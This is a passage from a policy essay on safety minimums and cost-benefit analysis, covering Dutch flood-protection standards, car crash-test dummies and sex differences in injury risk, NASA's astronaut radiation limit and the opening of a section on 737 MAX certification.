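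The critics are right that a duty with no stated price has no natural end. But removing the duty would leave the dose limit as the main protection for individuals. Limits are set at the most that regulators will tolerate, not at what operators can easily achieve, and HSE has found that its own limits rarely constrain operators. A stated maximum price per unit of dose would answer the objection about endless spending and keep operators improving below the limit, but it would also bring back the open pricing of health that the duty's defenders wanted to avoid.

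### When a limit harms the person it protects

Dose limits do not apply to patients. The Euratom article exempts medical exposures, and ICRP's *Radiological Protection in Medicine* (2007) explains that limits on patients' doses "would often do more harm than good". A patient's severe or life-threatening illness may be far more dangerous than the radiation. If a cancer patient reached the annual limit halfway through a course of radiotherapy, the treatment would have to stop while they still had cancer.

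ICRP protects patients by requiring doctors to justify the procedure for the individual patient and to keep the dose in proportion to the medical task. It treats relatives who comfort or care for a patient, and volunteers in medical research, differently from patients, and considers dose constraints appropriate for them.

The difference makes sense if limits are meant to stop some people from bearing too much risk for the benefit of others. A patient receives both the dose and the benefit, so a doctor can weigh one against the other. A research volunteer takes the dose largely for the sake of future patients, and should not have to bear unlimited risk however much those patients stand to gain. On this view, floors belong where one person takes the risk and another gets the benefit, so the medical exemption is not an argument against floors in general.

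Many safety rules have both benefits and drawbacks for the same people. In Sunstein's example, a ban on modified crops would spare poor consumers an uncertain hazard but also deprive them of cheap food. A strict minimum safety standard for a new kind of vehicle protects passengers from its dangers, but the delay it causes leaves them exposed to the dangers of the old kind. In such cases, a regulator has to compare the new product's risk with the risk the same people will face without it, not just check whether the product meets the limit.

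## Dutch flood defences: the same minimum for everyone, then cost and benefit

About 60 per cent of the Netherlands could flood from the sea, the large lakes or the major rivers, in some places to a depth of more than five metres. Since January 2017, Dutch law has required dikes to keep each person's yearly risk of dying in a flood to 1 in 100,000 or less. It requires an even safer dike where the benefits of the extra protection would outweigh the cost. *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2017), a handbook from the Expertise Network for Flood Protection, a Dutch advisory body, explains how officials arrived at the standards. The country began with cost-benefit analysis and added the minimum level of protection for each person about sixty years later.

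### After the flood of 1953

In February 1953 a storm surge flooded some 2,000 square kilometres of the south-western Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. Until then, engineers had raised dikes to withstand the highest water level recorded nearby. This worst-case rule considers only past floods, so it fails as soon as a storm breaks the record.

The government appointed a Delta Commission, for which the mathematician David van Dantzig treated dike height as an economic problem. A higher dike costs more to build but makes a flood less likely, so he looked for the height at which the total of building costs and expected flood damage was lowest. For Central Holland, the area with the most people and wealth, the commission calculated an appropriate flood probability of 1 in 125,000 a year. Engineers could not yet calculate how likely a given dike was to fail, so the standard was a water level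 that the dikes had to withstand, which the sea had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding each year.

The commission had a full calculation only for Central Holland, as Kind recounts in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (2014). For the rest of the coast, it compared the potential damage with that in Central Holland and ignored the cost of the dikes. Along the rivers, a committee in 1993 considered only two standards, 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,250, because it was worried about the environmental damage from earlier dike works. It chose the stricter standard, 1 in 1,250. The coastal and river standards became law in 1996.

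Another problem with the old standards was that they were based on the chance of a certain water level, though most people took a standard of 1 in 1,250 to be the chance of a flood. A dike can fail long before water reaches the top, for example through "piping", in which water seeps underneath and carries sand away until the dike collapses. Kind puts actual flood probabilities at two to five times the figures in the legal standards, partly because engineers had underestimated piping. The 2017 standards therefore limit the probability of flooding itself.

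### The cheapest combination of dikes and damage

The economic rule is to minimise total cost:

total cost = investment in dikes + present value of expected flood damage

The expected damage in any year is the flood probability P times the damage V that a flood would do. A simplified version of the problem shows what determines the answer. Suppose that making a flood ten times less likely always costs the same amount C, and that engineers can raise the dike in steps as small as they like. One more centimetre is worth adding as long as the damage it prevents each year exceeds a year's interest on its cost. With a discount rate δ, the best flood probability satisfies

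ln(10) × P × V = δ × C

The Dutch analysis used a discount rate of 5.5 per cent, which gives 1/P ≈ 42 × V/C. The optimum therefore depends on the ratio of the damage to the cost of preventing it. Kind's much more detailed model summed damage over 300 years and included economic growth, rising water and the fixed costs of each project, but the optimal standard was still close to 38 times this ratio.

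| Area | Flood damage in 2050 | Cost of a tenfold cut in flood probability | Damage ÷ cost | Optimal flood probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Rotterdam | €75.1bn | €348m | 216 | 1 in 13,700 |
| Betuwe | €70.8bn | €850m | 83 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Zutphen | €6.6bn | €35m | 189 | 1 in 8,700 |

The Betuwe, a region between two rivers, has nearly as much to lose as the area near Rotterdam, but it has very long dikes, so its optimal flood probability is five times as high. Zutphen has less than a tenth as much to lose as either, but gets a strict standard because its dikes are cheap to improve. These differences depend little on how dangerous a flood would be for any particular resident.

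In calculating the legal standards, officials valued each death at €6.7 million and added €12,500 for every person living in a flooded area, to cover lost mementoes and the inconvenience of evacuation. They assumed economic growth of 1.9 per cent a year and calculated the standards for 2050. The discount rate matters at least as much as the value placed on a life. In the simplified formula, halving the rate from 5.5 to 2.75 per cent would halve the optimal flood probability everywhere.

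Kind also added 8 per cent to material damage, because a household that could lose its home would pay more than its expected loss to avoid the risk. That figure applies if the government reimburses 75 per cent of losses. If it reimbursed only half, the addition would be 41 per cent. The cost-benefit optimum therefore depends partly on a reimbursement rate that nobody has promised and no law requires.

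### Why not make everything ten times safer?

In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended making every flood standard at least ten times stricter, partly because the population and wealth behind the dikes had grown so much since the 1960s. The committee had not compared costs with benefits. Kind did, and the results did not support a general tenfold increase. Standards along the Rhine and Meuse appeared too low, while many in the north and south-west already seemed relatively high. River floods would be deep and very damaging, whereas most floods from the sea would be shallower and cover less ground.

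The optimum is uncertain. Kind drew 10,000 combinations of values for the uncertain inputs and found that the upper end of the 80 per cent range was typically five times the lower end. For an estimate of 1 in 2,000, the range could run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The ranking of areas was much more stable, so the case for spending on the rivers first is stronger than the case for any exact estimate of the optimum.

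"Relatively high" is based on Kind's comparison of optimal flood probabilities with legal standards for water levels. The real chance of a flood was greater than those standards implied, so a coastal area could have an unnecessarily strict legal standard and still need stronger dikes.

### A limit on each person's risk

Kind's analysis was one of two studies that the government commissioned for the new standards. The other looked at the risk of death. From this work came the basic level of protection, which limits individual risk:

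individual risk = flood probability × mortality × (1 − evacuated fraction) ≤ 1 in 100,000 a year

Mortality is the share of the people present who would die, and depends mainly on how fast the water rises and how deep it gets. In past floods it was about 0.01, but it can reach 0.1 when water quickly fills a small, deep polder (low-lying land enclosed by dikes). Dividing the limit by the other two terms gives the highest flood probability the law can allow. If mortality is 0.1 and nobody gets out, this is 0.00001 ÷ 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

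| Mortality | Nobody evacuated | 90 per cent evacuated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100 a year |

The same guarantee can therefore require dikes of very different strength. It is also less cautious than Dutch policy on industrial hazards, which assumes that someone is always present and unprotected. For floods, the planners averaged over several evacuation scenarios, always including one in which the flood is a surprise and nobody leaves. They assumed relatively little evacuation in the crowded coastal areas, where many people would have to use the same roads.

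The planners calculated average mortality for each neighbourhood, meaning an area with the same four-digit postcode. The most endangered neighbourhood then determined the requirement for the whole dike segment, which is about 15 kilometres long on average. The other neighbourhoods behind that segment therefore get more than the minimum protection. Because the calculation uses neighbourhood averages, the risk on a low-lying street may still exceed 1 in 100,000. People who live on the water's side of the dikes have no guarantee, because the law sets no flood standard there.

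Each segment thus has two candidate standards, one from the limit on individual risk and one from the cost-benefit analysis. The stricter one applies:

allowed flood probability = the smaller of (limit from individual risk, economic optimum)

For example, if the individual-risk limit allows a flood probability of 1 in 1,000 and the economic optimum is 1 in 8,700, the standard is 1 in 8,700. If the optimum were 1 in 300, the standard would be 1 in 1,000.

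A dike that meets its standard will not do so forever, because the ground sinks and the water rises. The law therefore sets two flood probabilities for each segment: a limit that the dike must always meet, and a stricter alert value. Once the flood probability exceeds the alert value, the dike's manager must inform the minister and can start planning reinforcement. Kind estimated that an alert set in this way would leave about twenty years before the dike reached its economic limit, roughly as long as a large Dutch flood project takes.

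### The price of protecting a small polder

The minimum determines the standard for about a third of the 234 segments, according to the Expertise Network for Flood Protection. It therefore constrains decisions much more often than HSE's limits on individual risk, which British operators mostly meet already. It requires the most protection in deep polders, where a flood would kill a large share of the people present.

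Suppose that 1,000 people live in such a polder and that a flood would kill 100 of them, with no chance to evacuate. At €6.7 million per death, plus €330 million of other damage, a flood would cost €1 billion. If cutting the flood probability tenfold costs €42 million, the simplified formula gives an economically optimal flood probability of about 1 in 1,000 a year. Each resident's annual risk of dying in a flood would then be about 1 in 10,000, ten times the legal limit.

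Meeting the limit requires a flood probability of 1 in 10,000, which costs another €42 million. The extra protection prevents an expected €900,000 of damage a year, worth about €16 million today at a 5.5 per cent discount rate. The remaining €26 million is the net cost of the minimum. That is about €22 million for each death avoided, over three times the value that the cost-benefit analysis places on a life.

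Suppose instead that 10,000 people lived behind the same dike, with ten times as much property. A flood would cost €10 billion, and the economic optimum would itself be about 1 in 10,000, so the minimum would add no cost. With the same dike, each resident faces the same danger in both polders, but cost-benefit analysis alone would give better protection to people with more neighbours to share the cost. The minimum removes this disadvantage for small communities.

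Whether that is worth €26 million is a moral question. Someone who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible has a good reason to say no, because the money might save more lives behind another dike. But the residents of the small polder could rightly point out that their small number doesn't make them any easier to rescue.

They would pay only part of the bill. Under the funding rules in the 2017 handbook, central government pays half the cost of a subsidised reinforcement. The water authorities, the regional bodies that manage most Dutch dikes, together pay 40 per cent, and the one responsible for the dike pays the other 10 per cent. In the example, the local authority would pay €4.2 million of the extra €42 million. A national minimum would be hard to sustain if each polder had to finance its own reinforcements.

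### Many deaths at once

Neither candidate standard gives extra weight to a disaster that kills thousands of people at once. Officials therefore also examined societal risk for the whole country, because a single storm can break dikes in several places.

Officials compared the national flood risk with reference values, which allow for how useful a risk is and how voluntarily people accept it. If all the new standards were met, the probability of a flood killing 10,000 people would be about 1 in 100,000 a year, and officials judged the national risk low enough.

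The possibility of mass casualties nevertheless influenced the standards for six segments, all in the south-west, where the rivers meet the sea. These segments protect areas such as eastern Rotterdam, the Alblasserwaard polder and the island of Dordrecht. This makes the Dutch system slightly more cautious than a minimum standard followed by a cost-benefit calculation, but only in these few places.

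### The same guarantee with a weaker dike

The law requires a review of the standards every twelve years. The first review found that officials could consider changing the standards for 36 segments. A January 2026 letter to parliament from the Dutch infrastructure ministry, *Stand van zaken op verschillende onderwerpen binnen het waterveiligheidsdomein* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026), announced plans to change the standards for eleven of these segments, in each case to a less strict one.

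Most are on the Wadden Islands, off the north coast. On Schiermonnikoog, the allowed flood probability would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 a year, and on one segment of Terschelling from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 100. The limit on individual risk stays at 1 in 100,000. The allowed probabilities would rise because the ministry now considers the earlier estimate of how many people could reach a safe, dry place in time too pessimistic, and because simulations of how a flood would spread have improved. Studies of the islands had found enough places to shelter.

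Under the formula, the risk depends heavily on this estimate. With a flood probability of 1 in 100, mortality times the share of people left behind can be at most 0.001. If 1 per cent of those caught in the flood would die, 90 per cent of the islanders must get to safety beforehand. If only half did, the risk would be 5 in 100,000, five times the limit, even though the dike met the legal standard.

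Regional politicians asked for a different standard for the islands. The minister refused, arguing that the whole country should use the same method and that needlessly strict standards take money from dikes that urgently need it. This argument is reasonable if the new estimates are right, and ignoring better evidence would also be unfair to people elsewhere. But Hansson's warning about predicting human behaviour applies here, because nobody will know how many islanders leave in time until a flood comes, whereas an engineer can inspect a dike beforehand. The decision has an immediate effect on Schiermonnikoog, where most of a planned reinforcement would no longer be necessary.

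### What remains to be built by 2050

The law gives dike managers until 1 January 2050 to meet the standards. *Deltaprogramma 2026*, the Nationaal Deltaprogramma's annual report on flood protection and fresh water, reports that 80 per cent of people had the basic level of protection in 2020 and that the figure should reach 83 per cent in 2030. The increase represents about 251,000 people, so the remaining 17 per cent would be roughly 1.4 million. Giving them all the minimum by 2050 would require nearly three times the pace of the 2020s.

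The construction figures are no more encouraging. The ministry reported in its letter that 230 of the 1,400 kilometres of dike in need of reinforcement met the standard after about ten years of work, or about 23 kilometres a year. Finishing the other 1,170 kilometres by the deadline would require an average of about 49 a year, more than double the pace so far. Progress need not be even, since large projects take years to prepare and the managers now have more experience.

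Projects have become slower and more expensive since the reinforcement programme began in 2014, and costs are rising faster than inflation. The January letter announced an agreement between the state and the water authorities to plan projects jointly, settle their terms earlier and share the financial risks better. The ministry's *Antwoord op de vragen over het jaarverslag van het Deltafonds*, its answers to parliament about the 2025 accounts of the national water fund, adds that the agreement includes extra money for 2030 to 2036.

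The Nationaal Deltaprogramma estimates that its measures from 2015 to 2050 will cost about €38 billion, give or take €4 billion, against a budget of €29 billion. The estimate had fallen since the previous year but still exceeded the budget by €9 billion. It also covers fresh water and adaptation to extreme weather, so the dikes account for only part of the cost. Guaranteeing everyone the same minimum protection accounts for a smaller part still, because many dikes would need reinforcement on economic grounds alone.

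On 7 September 2026 the Delta Commissioner, Co Verdaas, gave the government a review of the long-term course of the programme he oversees. According to the Nationaal Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026), continuing as before was "no option". The climate was changing faster than planners had expected, and technology alone would not be enough. The review called for far more measures against rising seas and higher river flows, including new pumps, land set aside for wider rivers, and preparations to replace the Maeslantkering, the storm surge barrier near Rotterdam.

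The Netherlands spends about 1 per cent of GDP on water, just over €11 billion a year, and delta commissioner Verdaas wanted at least 2 per cent (DutchNews, *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*, 2026). Much of this would go to problems other than dangerous floods. Verdaas gave the warning after a severe summer drought, and also expected farmers to change their crops and households to put up with flooded cellars more often.

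Rising water makes the legal limit on individual risk more expensive to meet, even if the limit stays the same. A dike of fixed height becomes less safe every year, so some of the money goes to maintaining existing protection. The Nationaal Deltaprogramma's *Deltaprogramma 2027* (2026), published a week after the warning, kept the goal of basic protection for everyone behind the dikes by 2050. The government plans to decide in 2030 whether the dike programme needs more money to meet that goal.

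## Car crash tests: whose body sets the minimum

Seat belts and airbags work better for some builds than for others, so a minimum standard of crash protection has to specify the occupant's build as well as the type of crash. In American tests, the dummy in the driver's seat has usually represented an average man. Women suffer more injuries than men in comparable crashes, but researchers disagree about the size of the difference and how much of it better dummies could remove.

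The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has two main ways of influencing how cars perform in a crash. The first is a floor constraint, a set of federal standards that every new car must meet. In the frontal crash standard, for example, the chest of a dummy representing an average man may compress by at most 63 mm, and a car that exceeds this limit cannot make up for it with better brakes. The second is the New Car Assessment Program, which dates from 1978 and now gives cars one to five stars. A carmaker may legally sell a one-star car, but buyers will see the rating on the window sticker.

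*You Can't Learn A Lot from a Dummy* (Vogel, 2026) describes how NHTSA's rating tests imitate a few common crashes. In the frontal test, the car hits a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour with belted dummies in both front seats. In one side test, a 3,000-pound barrier strikes the car at 38.5 miles per hour. In the other, the car slides into a narrow pole at 20 miles per hour. NHTSA also rates how easily the car rolls over.

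### From a sensor reading to a probability

Sensors in a dummy measure forces, accelerations and how far the chest compresses. To turn these readings into a probability of injury, researchers put the dummy and donated human bodies through the same impact, then relate the bodies' injuries to the dummy's readings.

Euro NCAP, the European counterpart of the star ratings, long used such a curve for the chest of the average-man dummy. Ellway, Sandner and colleagues report in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* that a compression of 22 mm meant a 5 per cent risk of serious injury, 42 mm meant 25 per cent and 50 mm meant 50 per cent. Risk therefore rose more between 42 and 50 mm than between 22 and 42 mm.

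NHTSA's frontal rating combines the risks to different parts of the body as if they were independent:

combined risk = 1 − (1 − p_head)(1 − p_neck)(1 − p_chest)(1 − p_thigh)

If the risks are 2 per cent for the head, 2 for the neck, 5 for the chest and 1 for the thigh, the combined risk is about 10 per cent. If the chest risk rises to 25 per cent, the combined risk is 29 per cent.

Each curve applies only to one dummy and the people it represents. Euro NCAP's chest compression limits in its 35 km/h frontal test show how much the curves differ. Every limit in the right-hand column is based on the tolerance of a 65-year-old.

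| Dummy | Limit for best performance | Limit for minimum performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid III, small woman | 18 mm | 34 mm |
| Hybrid III, average man | 20 mm | 42 mm |
| THOR, average man | 29 mm | 54 mm |

THOR is the intended successor to the older Hybrid III crash-test dummy. A chest compression of 38 mm is acceptable for the average male Hybrid III but too high for the small female dummy. The average male versions of Hybrid III and THOR also have different limits because their chests respond differently to the same blow.

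A car that passes a crash test with one body may protect another less well. Suppose a seat belt holds its wearer back with a constant force F, set so that a 78 kg man stops just short of the steering wheel. If we ignore the airbag, a person of mass m moving at speed v stops in a distance of mv²/2F. A 49 kg woman in the same belt at the same speed stops in 63 per cent of the man's distance, with 1.6 times his deceleration. Her smaller rib cage takes the same force as his, although a lower force could have used the remaining space to slow her more gently.

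Most car models protect men better than women against whiplash, but some protect women better. In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, Svensson (2026) tested seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4 at 16 km/h, using dummies of average size for each sex. Both seats had protected women and men differently against neck injury in real crashes. The two dummies' responses differed noticeably, and Svensson concludes that results for one sex are not enough to predict results for the other.

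### An average man and a scaled-down woman

The first dummy designed specifically for car crashes appeared in 1968. Its inventor, Samuel Alderson, gave it the weight distribution of an average man. The Hybrid III followed in 1976, and Vogel says it is still the dummy that NHTSA uses most. The male version represents a man who is 5 feet 9 inches tall and weighs 171 pounds (78 kg), according to *Car-crash injury risks are higher for women* (McMurray and McAvoy, 2025).

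Engineers scaled the average man's body down to represent a small woman, 4 feet 11 inches tall and 108 pounds (49 kg). Only about one woman in 20 is smaller, which puts her at the 5th percentile. NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) says the early designers wanted to represent more extreme body sizes, and also scaled the average man up to represent a large one. If injury risk changed steadily with size, a car that protected both extremes would also protect everyone in between. Vogel objects that the scaled dummies lack female physiology and that none of the dummies NHTSA uses represents a woman of average size.

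The frontal compliance tests under the federal standard include a dummy representing a small woman, as a rule published by NHTSA confirms, and some of them put it in the driver's seat. The headline of McMurray and McAvoy's article is therefore wrong to say that the government has used only male dummies for years. The complaint fits the star ratings better, because the small female dummy is a passenger in their frontal and side barrier tests and drives only in the pole test. In frontal crashes, a small woman at the wheel is thus covered by the legal minimum but not by the star ratings on which carmakers compete.

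### How much more often women are hurt

The most quoted figure is from 2019, when Jason Forman and colleagues at the University of Virginia reported that belted women had 73 per cent higher odds of serious injury in a frontal crash than belted men. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 2 per cent of the men were seriously injured, about 3.4 per cent of the women would be.

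The researchers used federal investigations of nearly 23,000 frontal crashes between 1998 and 2015, involving more than 31,000 people aged 13 or over. They controlled for collision severity, age, height, body mass index and the car's model year, but not for the type of car. The difference was largest for the legs and feet.

A later study by NHTSA's analysts, *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes* (Craig, Atwood and colleagues, 2026), used more data, combining investigations from 2000 to 2022, and included occupants in every seat, belted or not. The analysts built a separate model for each of 25 injury outcomes in each of six types of crash, 150 in all, and controlled for up to 23 other characteristics of the person, car and crash. Women had significantly higher odds of injury in 39 models (26 per cent), and men in none. In the other 111, women's odds were higher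 in 81 and men's in 30, but these differences could be due to chance.

If sex made no difference, about four of the 150 models would show significantly higher odds for women by chance. But the 39 results are not independent, because a broken ankle counts under both "foot and ankle" and "lower extremity", and every frontal crash appears again in the model that combines crash types.

The next table gives women's odds divided by men's for overall severity. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

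| Injury | Frontal crashes | All crashes except rollovers | Rollovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse | 1.46* | 1.39* | 1.55* |
| Serious or worse | 1.16 | 1.15 | 1.61* |
| Severe or worse | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.25 |
| Fatal | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.05 |

The clear differences between women and men were in moderate injuries, except in rollovers, which involved only about 4 per cent of the occupants. In frontal crashes, women had more than twice men's odds of a moderate or worse foot or ankle injury. Men had higher odds of serious head injury and death in four of the six crash types, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Side and rear impacts showed few clear differences.

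The data lacked at least one relevant detail for about 68 per cent of occupants, and the analysts filled these gaps statistically. An earlier version of the study, from 2023, found a roughly even split between the sexes in injuries to particular body regions, but only because it mistakenly left out people who had no injury to the region in question, so that result is not evidence of equal protection.

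NHTSA presented the 2026 results as confirmation that it needs a new female dummy, but the study did not test whether a different dummy would lead to safer cars. It also raises doubts about choosing a small woman as the hard case, because height was not significantly associated with 86 per cent of the injuries studied, while age and obesity often were. Height and sex are hard to separate statistically, but the occupant most at risk may well be old rather than small. Ellway and colleagues estimated that an elderly occupant is about twice as likely to be injured as a younger one.

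### Smaller cars and newer cars

Much of the difference in injury risk between women and men comes from the cars they drive and the crashes they have, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. In IIHS's *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* (2021), about 70 per cent of the women crashed in ordinary cars, compared with about 60 per cent of the men. More than 20 per cent of the men crashed in pickups, compared with fewer than 5 per cent of the women. When one vehicle hit another from the side or behind, men were also more likely to be driving the striking vehicle, whose driver is safer.

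Brumbelow and Jermakian first compared all frontal crashes and found women three times as likely as men to suffer a moderate injury and twice as likely to suffer a serious one. They then kept only crashes in which a difference in vehicle size would have mattered little and a front airbag had deployed. In these crashes, women were still twice as likely to be moderately injured, but *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males* (Brumbelow and Jermakian, 2021) reports that the odds of a serious injury other than to the arms or legs were essentially equal for women and men.

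This weakens the case for a new dummy more than it does the case for protecting women. A woman in a light car hit by a pickup is in just as much danger even if a man in her seat would be equally hurt. But a different dummy would do little for her, and neither would the frontal rating, because crashing a car into a fixed barrier doesn't reproduce a collision with a heavier vehicle.

The gap between women's and men's risk of dying in a crash is smaller in newer cars. Noh, Atwood and colleagues (2022), in *Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts*, compared drivers and front passengers in the same vehicles, who had therefore been through the same crash. A woman's risk of death was about 18 per cent higher than a man's in cars from model years up to 2009, 6.3 per cent higher in those from 2010 to 2020, and 2.9 per cent higher in those from 2015 to 2020. The last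 difference was not statistically significant.

The figure in *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes* (Abrams and Bass, 2024) is less encouraging. In crashes from 2010 to 2020, a 25-year-old woman in a passenger car had a 12 per cent higher risk of death than a man of the same age. That figure includes old cars as well as new ones, so it doesn't contradict the improvement in new models. The evidence that the gap has narrowed is weaker for injuries. Craig and colleagues compared cars from before and after 2009 in 36 models, and women's relative odds of injury fell in 21, but only one of these changes was significant.

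Men are much more likely than women to die in a crash in any given year. But that risk depends partly on how often people crash, which a crash test cannot limit. The test is meant to provide assurance about how the car will perform once a crash happens, and women have reason to think that assurance is weaker for them.

### A more lifelike small woman

NHTSA's new dummy, the THOR-05F, also represents a 5th-percentile woman, but its shape and crash response are based on female bodies. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Design* (2025), it has more than 150 sensors and collects three times as many injury measurements as current dummies. Its sensors include pressure sensors in the abdomen, which matter when a lap belt slides off the hips. In a 2019 crash in Ireland, Maria Weston Kuhn's lap belt slid off her hips and ruptured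 her intestines. McMurray and McAvoy report that she has since lobbied Congress to require the new dummy.

*NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) scores how closely the THOR-05F and the Hybrid III small woman dummy match human bodies in the same impacts. Lower scores are better, and the target is below 2. The THOR-05F averages 1.21 and the Hybrid III averages 2.66. The largest difference is in the chest, where the THOR-05F scores 1.50 and the Hybrid III scores 4.25. However, part of the chest assessment still relies on data scaled from men.

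A lifelike dummy chest also breaks more easily. In rear-seat tests of the dummy's 2018 version, the ribs bent and instruments failed. After a redesign, the dummy withstood the same test with only a slightly worse chest score.

Some American carmakers object to the new dummy, arguing that it may exaggerate injury risks and undervalue seat belts and airbags. IIHS says its current dummies are doing a good job. The carmakers' objection should be checked against data, because engineers who tuned a seat belt to a false reading could make it protect real women less well. NHTSA has not finished the injury criteria that convert the dummy's readings into risks, and it still has to test the dummy in a range of current cars.

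NHTSA published the design of the THOR-05F in November 2025, so carmakers can already buy the dummy and experiment with it. NHTSA must issue a final rule before the dummy can become part of the ratings or standards. NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* gave 2027 or 2028 as the earliest expected use in new-car testing. The She DRIVES Act, a Senate bill, would make NHTSA add the dummy to its regulations within 15 days of becoming law. The bill has been on the Senate's calendar since July 2025 but had not passed by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *Congress wants women in the crash test, not just men*. A simpler change would put the existing small female dummy in the driver's seat for the frontal rating. NHTSA's *Roadmap for Mid-Term Potential Updates to NCAP Evaluations* lists that change as a medium-term item and the THOR-05F as a long-term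 one.

### One radiation limit for every astronaut

NASA based its radiation limit for astronauts on the body most susceptible to radiation. Since 2022, astronauts of any age or sex may receive no more than 600 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) over a career. NASA calculated this limit for a 35-year-old woman and estimates that the dose would raise her lifetime risk of dying of cancer by about 3 percentage points.

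Suppose an older man's added risk per unit of dose is two-thirds that of the woman whose risk sets the common limit of 600 mSv. At that limit, his added risk is 2 percentage points. A limit set for him alone, at the same risk as hers, would be 900 mSv, so the common limit cuts the time he could spend in space by a third and lowers his added risk by 1 percentage point. He might prefer the extra flights. The common limit gives women equal access to missions, because NASA's earlier limits varied by age and sex and younger women reached theirs first.

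The earlier rule required 95 per cent confidence that the added risk would stay below 3 points, but the new one uses the average estimate, so some young women may receive a larger dose than before.

Carmakers could not simply copy this approach. Less radiation is safer for everyone, so a limit that protects the most susceptible astronaut protects the others too, but a gentler seat belt can endanger heavier people. In the earlier example, giving the 49 kg woman the same deceleration as the man would require 37 per cent less force. With that force, the man would need 1.6 times the distance to stop and would hit the steering wheel. Cars therefore need belts and airbags that adapt to the occupant, and regulators can only check for that by testing several bodies.

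Euro NCAP began testing protection for a wider range of occupants in 2026. Its 35 km/h frontal test uses a dummy representing a small woman in the driver's seat and one representing an average man beside her. Sled tests and computer simulations add a large man and other combinations of seat and speed.

### What buyers can see

Without ratings, a carmaker that spends money on a stronger passenger compartment has trouble proving the improvement to customers. Star ratings make the difference visible, and Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) notes that carmakers covet five stars. Ratings can also become stricter without a new law. Euro NCAP took its original minimum limits from work done for European legislation, then added a more demanding level to separate good cars from adequate ones. In 2015 it tightened the minimum requirement for chest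 compression from 50 to 42 mm, which halved the risk at the limit.

This kind of competition can help people the tests don't represent. IIHS found that both men and women had lower odds of most injuries in cars with good ratings in its frontal and side tests, and in comparable frontal crashes the benefit was often greater for women. A compartment that doesn't collapse protects anyone inside it. Competition is less reliable where a design has to favour one body over another, as with seat belt force, because protecting a body that isn't in the test doesn't improve a car's rating.

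A car's rating depends on the scoring rule as well as the choice of dummy. Euro NCAP sets the final stars by the weakest of four stages, from safe driving to rescue after a crash, so excellent brakes cannot fully make up for poor crash protection. Within the crash stage, however, it no longer scores adult protection by the worst body region of either the driver or the passenger, and instead adds up points for each dummy. A good result for the male dummy can therefore offset a mediocre one for the female dummy, although a zero for a critical region such as the head or chest rules out a fifth star.

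Equal protection may become a selling point. In October 2026, Volvo Cars advertised research that it said proved its cars protected women and men equally. Buyers cannot easily compare Volvo with other makes on this until an independent body tests them all the same way.

Pedestrians are in a weaker position than any occupant, because they do not choose the car that hits them and its buyer has little reason to pay for their safety. NHTSA released its first pedestrian protection results in September 2026, 48 years after the rating programme began. *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* lists 102 models from ten carmakers that met the criteria. At the industry's request, NHTSA postponed by a year its plan to add automatic braking for pedestrians to the ratings for 2026 models.

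A legal minimum could protect pedestrians without relying on buyers. Federal rules were due to require automatic emergency braking, including systems that avoid hitting pedestrians, from September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed extending the deadline for major carmakers to September 2031. Almost all new cars already have some form of automatic braking, but NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for evidence on unnecessary braking, which can cause crashes.

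These are reasonable grounds for caution about an unreliable system. But while buyers can see that a car has automatic braking, few will know how well it works at night. The delay will do little harm if carmakers improve the system anyway, but if they wait for the requirement, most of the harm will fall on people who cross the road after dark.

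## The Boeing 737 MAX: a certified minimum under competition

Under US rules, a system failure that would destroy an airliner must have a probability of no more than about 1 in a billion per flight hour, and no single failure may be able to cause it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, found that Boeing's 737 MAX met this minimum and certified the aircraft in March 2017. Little more than two years later, two had crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had used wrong assumptions to show that the aircraft met the minimum, which the FAA had not relaxed.

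### One in a billion

Engineers grade each possible failure by the harm it would do, and the grade determines how often that failure may happen. The limits in the table come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance. The last column shows how often a failure at the limit would occur in a fleet of 400 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Grade | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Frequency in the fleet |
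|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 1,200 a year |
| Major | Significantly more work or smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 | 12 a year |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | One in 8 years |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | One in 830 years |

The one-in-a-billion limit dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. For Concorde, they wanted the combined rate of all such system failures to stay below 1 in 10 million per flight hour. Checking that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, allowing each a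 rate of 1 in a billion per flight hour.

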